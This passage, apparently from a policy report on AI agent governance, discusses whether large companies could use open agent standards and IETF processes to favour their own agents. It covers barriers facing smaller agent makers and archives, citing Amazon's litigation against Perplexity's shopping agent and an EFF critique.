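Large companies might also use open standards to favour their own agents. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation and wrote *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). A2A Protocol presents the foundation's neutral governance as protection against "single-vendor constraints". No single company can easily take over, because Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are also members. But several large companies may share interests that a small agent maker doesn't have, such as a preference for expensive certification.

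Supporting an open protocol also doesn't oblige a company to admit other companies' agents, so a common message format doesn't guarantee access. Amazon has backed the foundation since its launch while fighting in court to keep Perplexity's agent out of its online shop. This isn't evidence that Amazon has shaped a standard to favour itself.

An open standards process can also create barriers. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argued in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that work at the IETF threatens automated access to public information. Such access helps people find, preserve and study what is online. A large company can negotiate with the websites it needs, but a small archive or a new agent company may have to accept whatever the standard allows.
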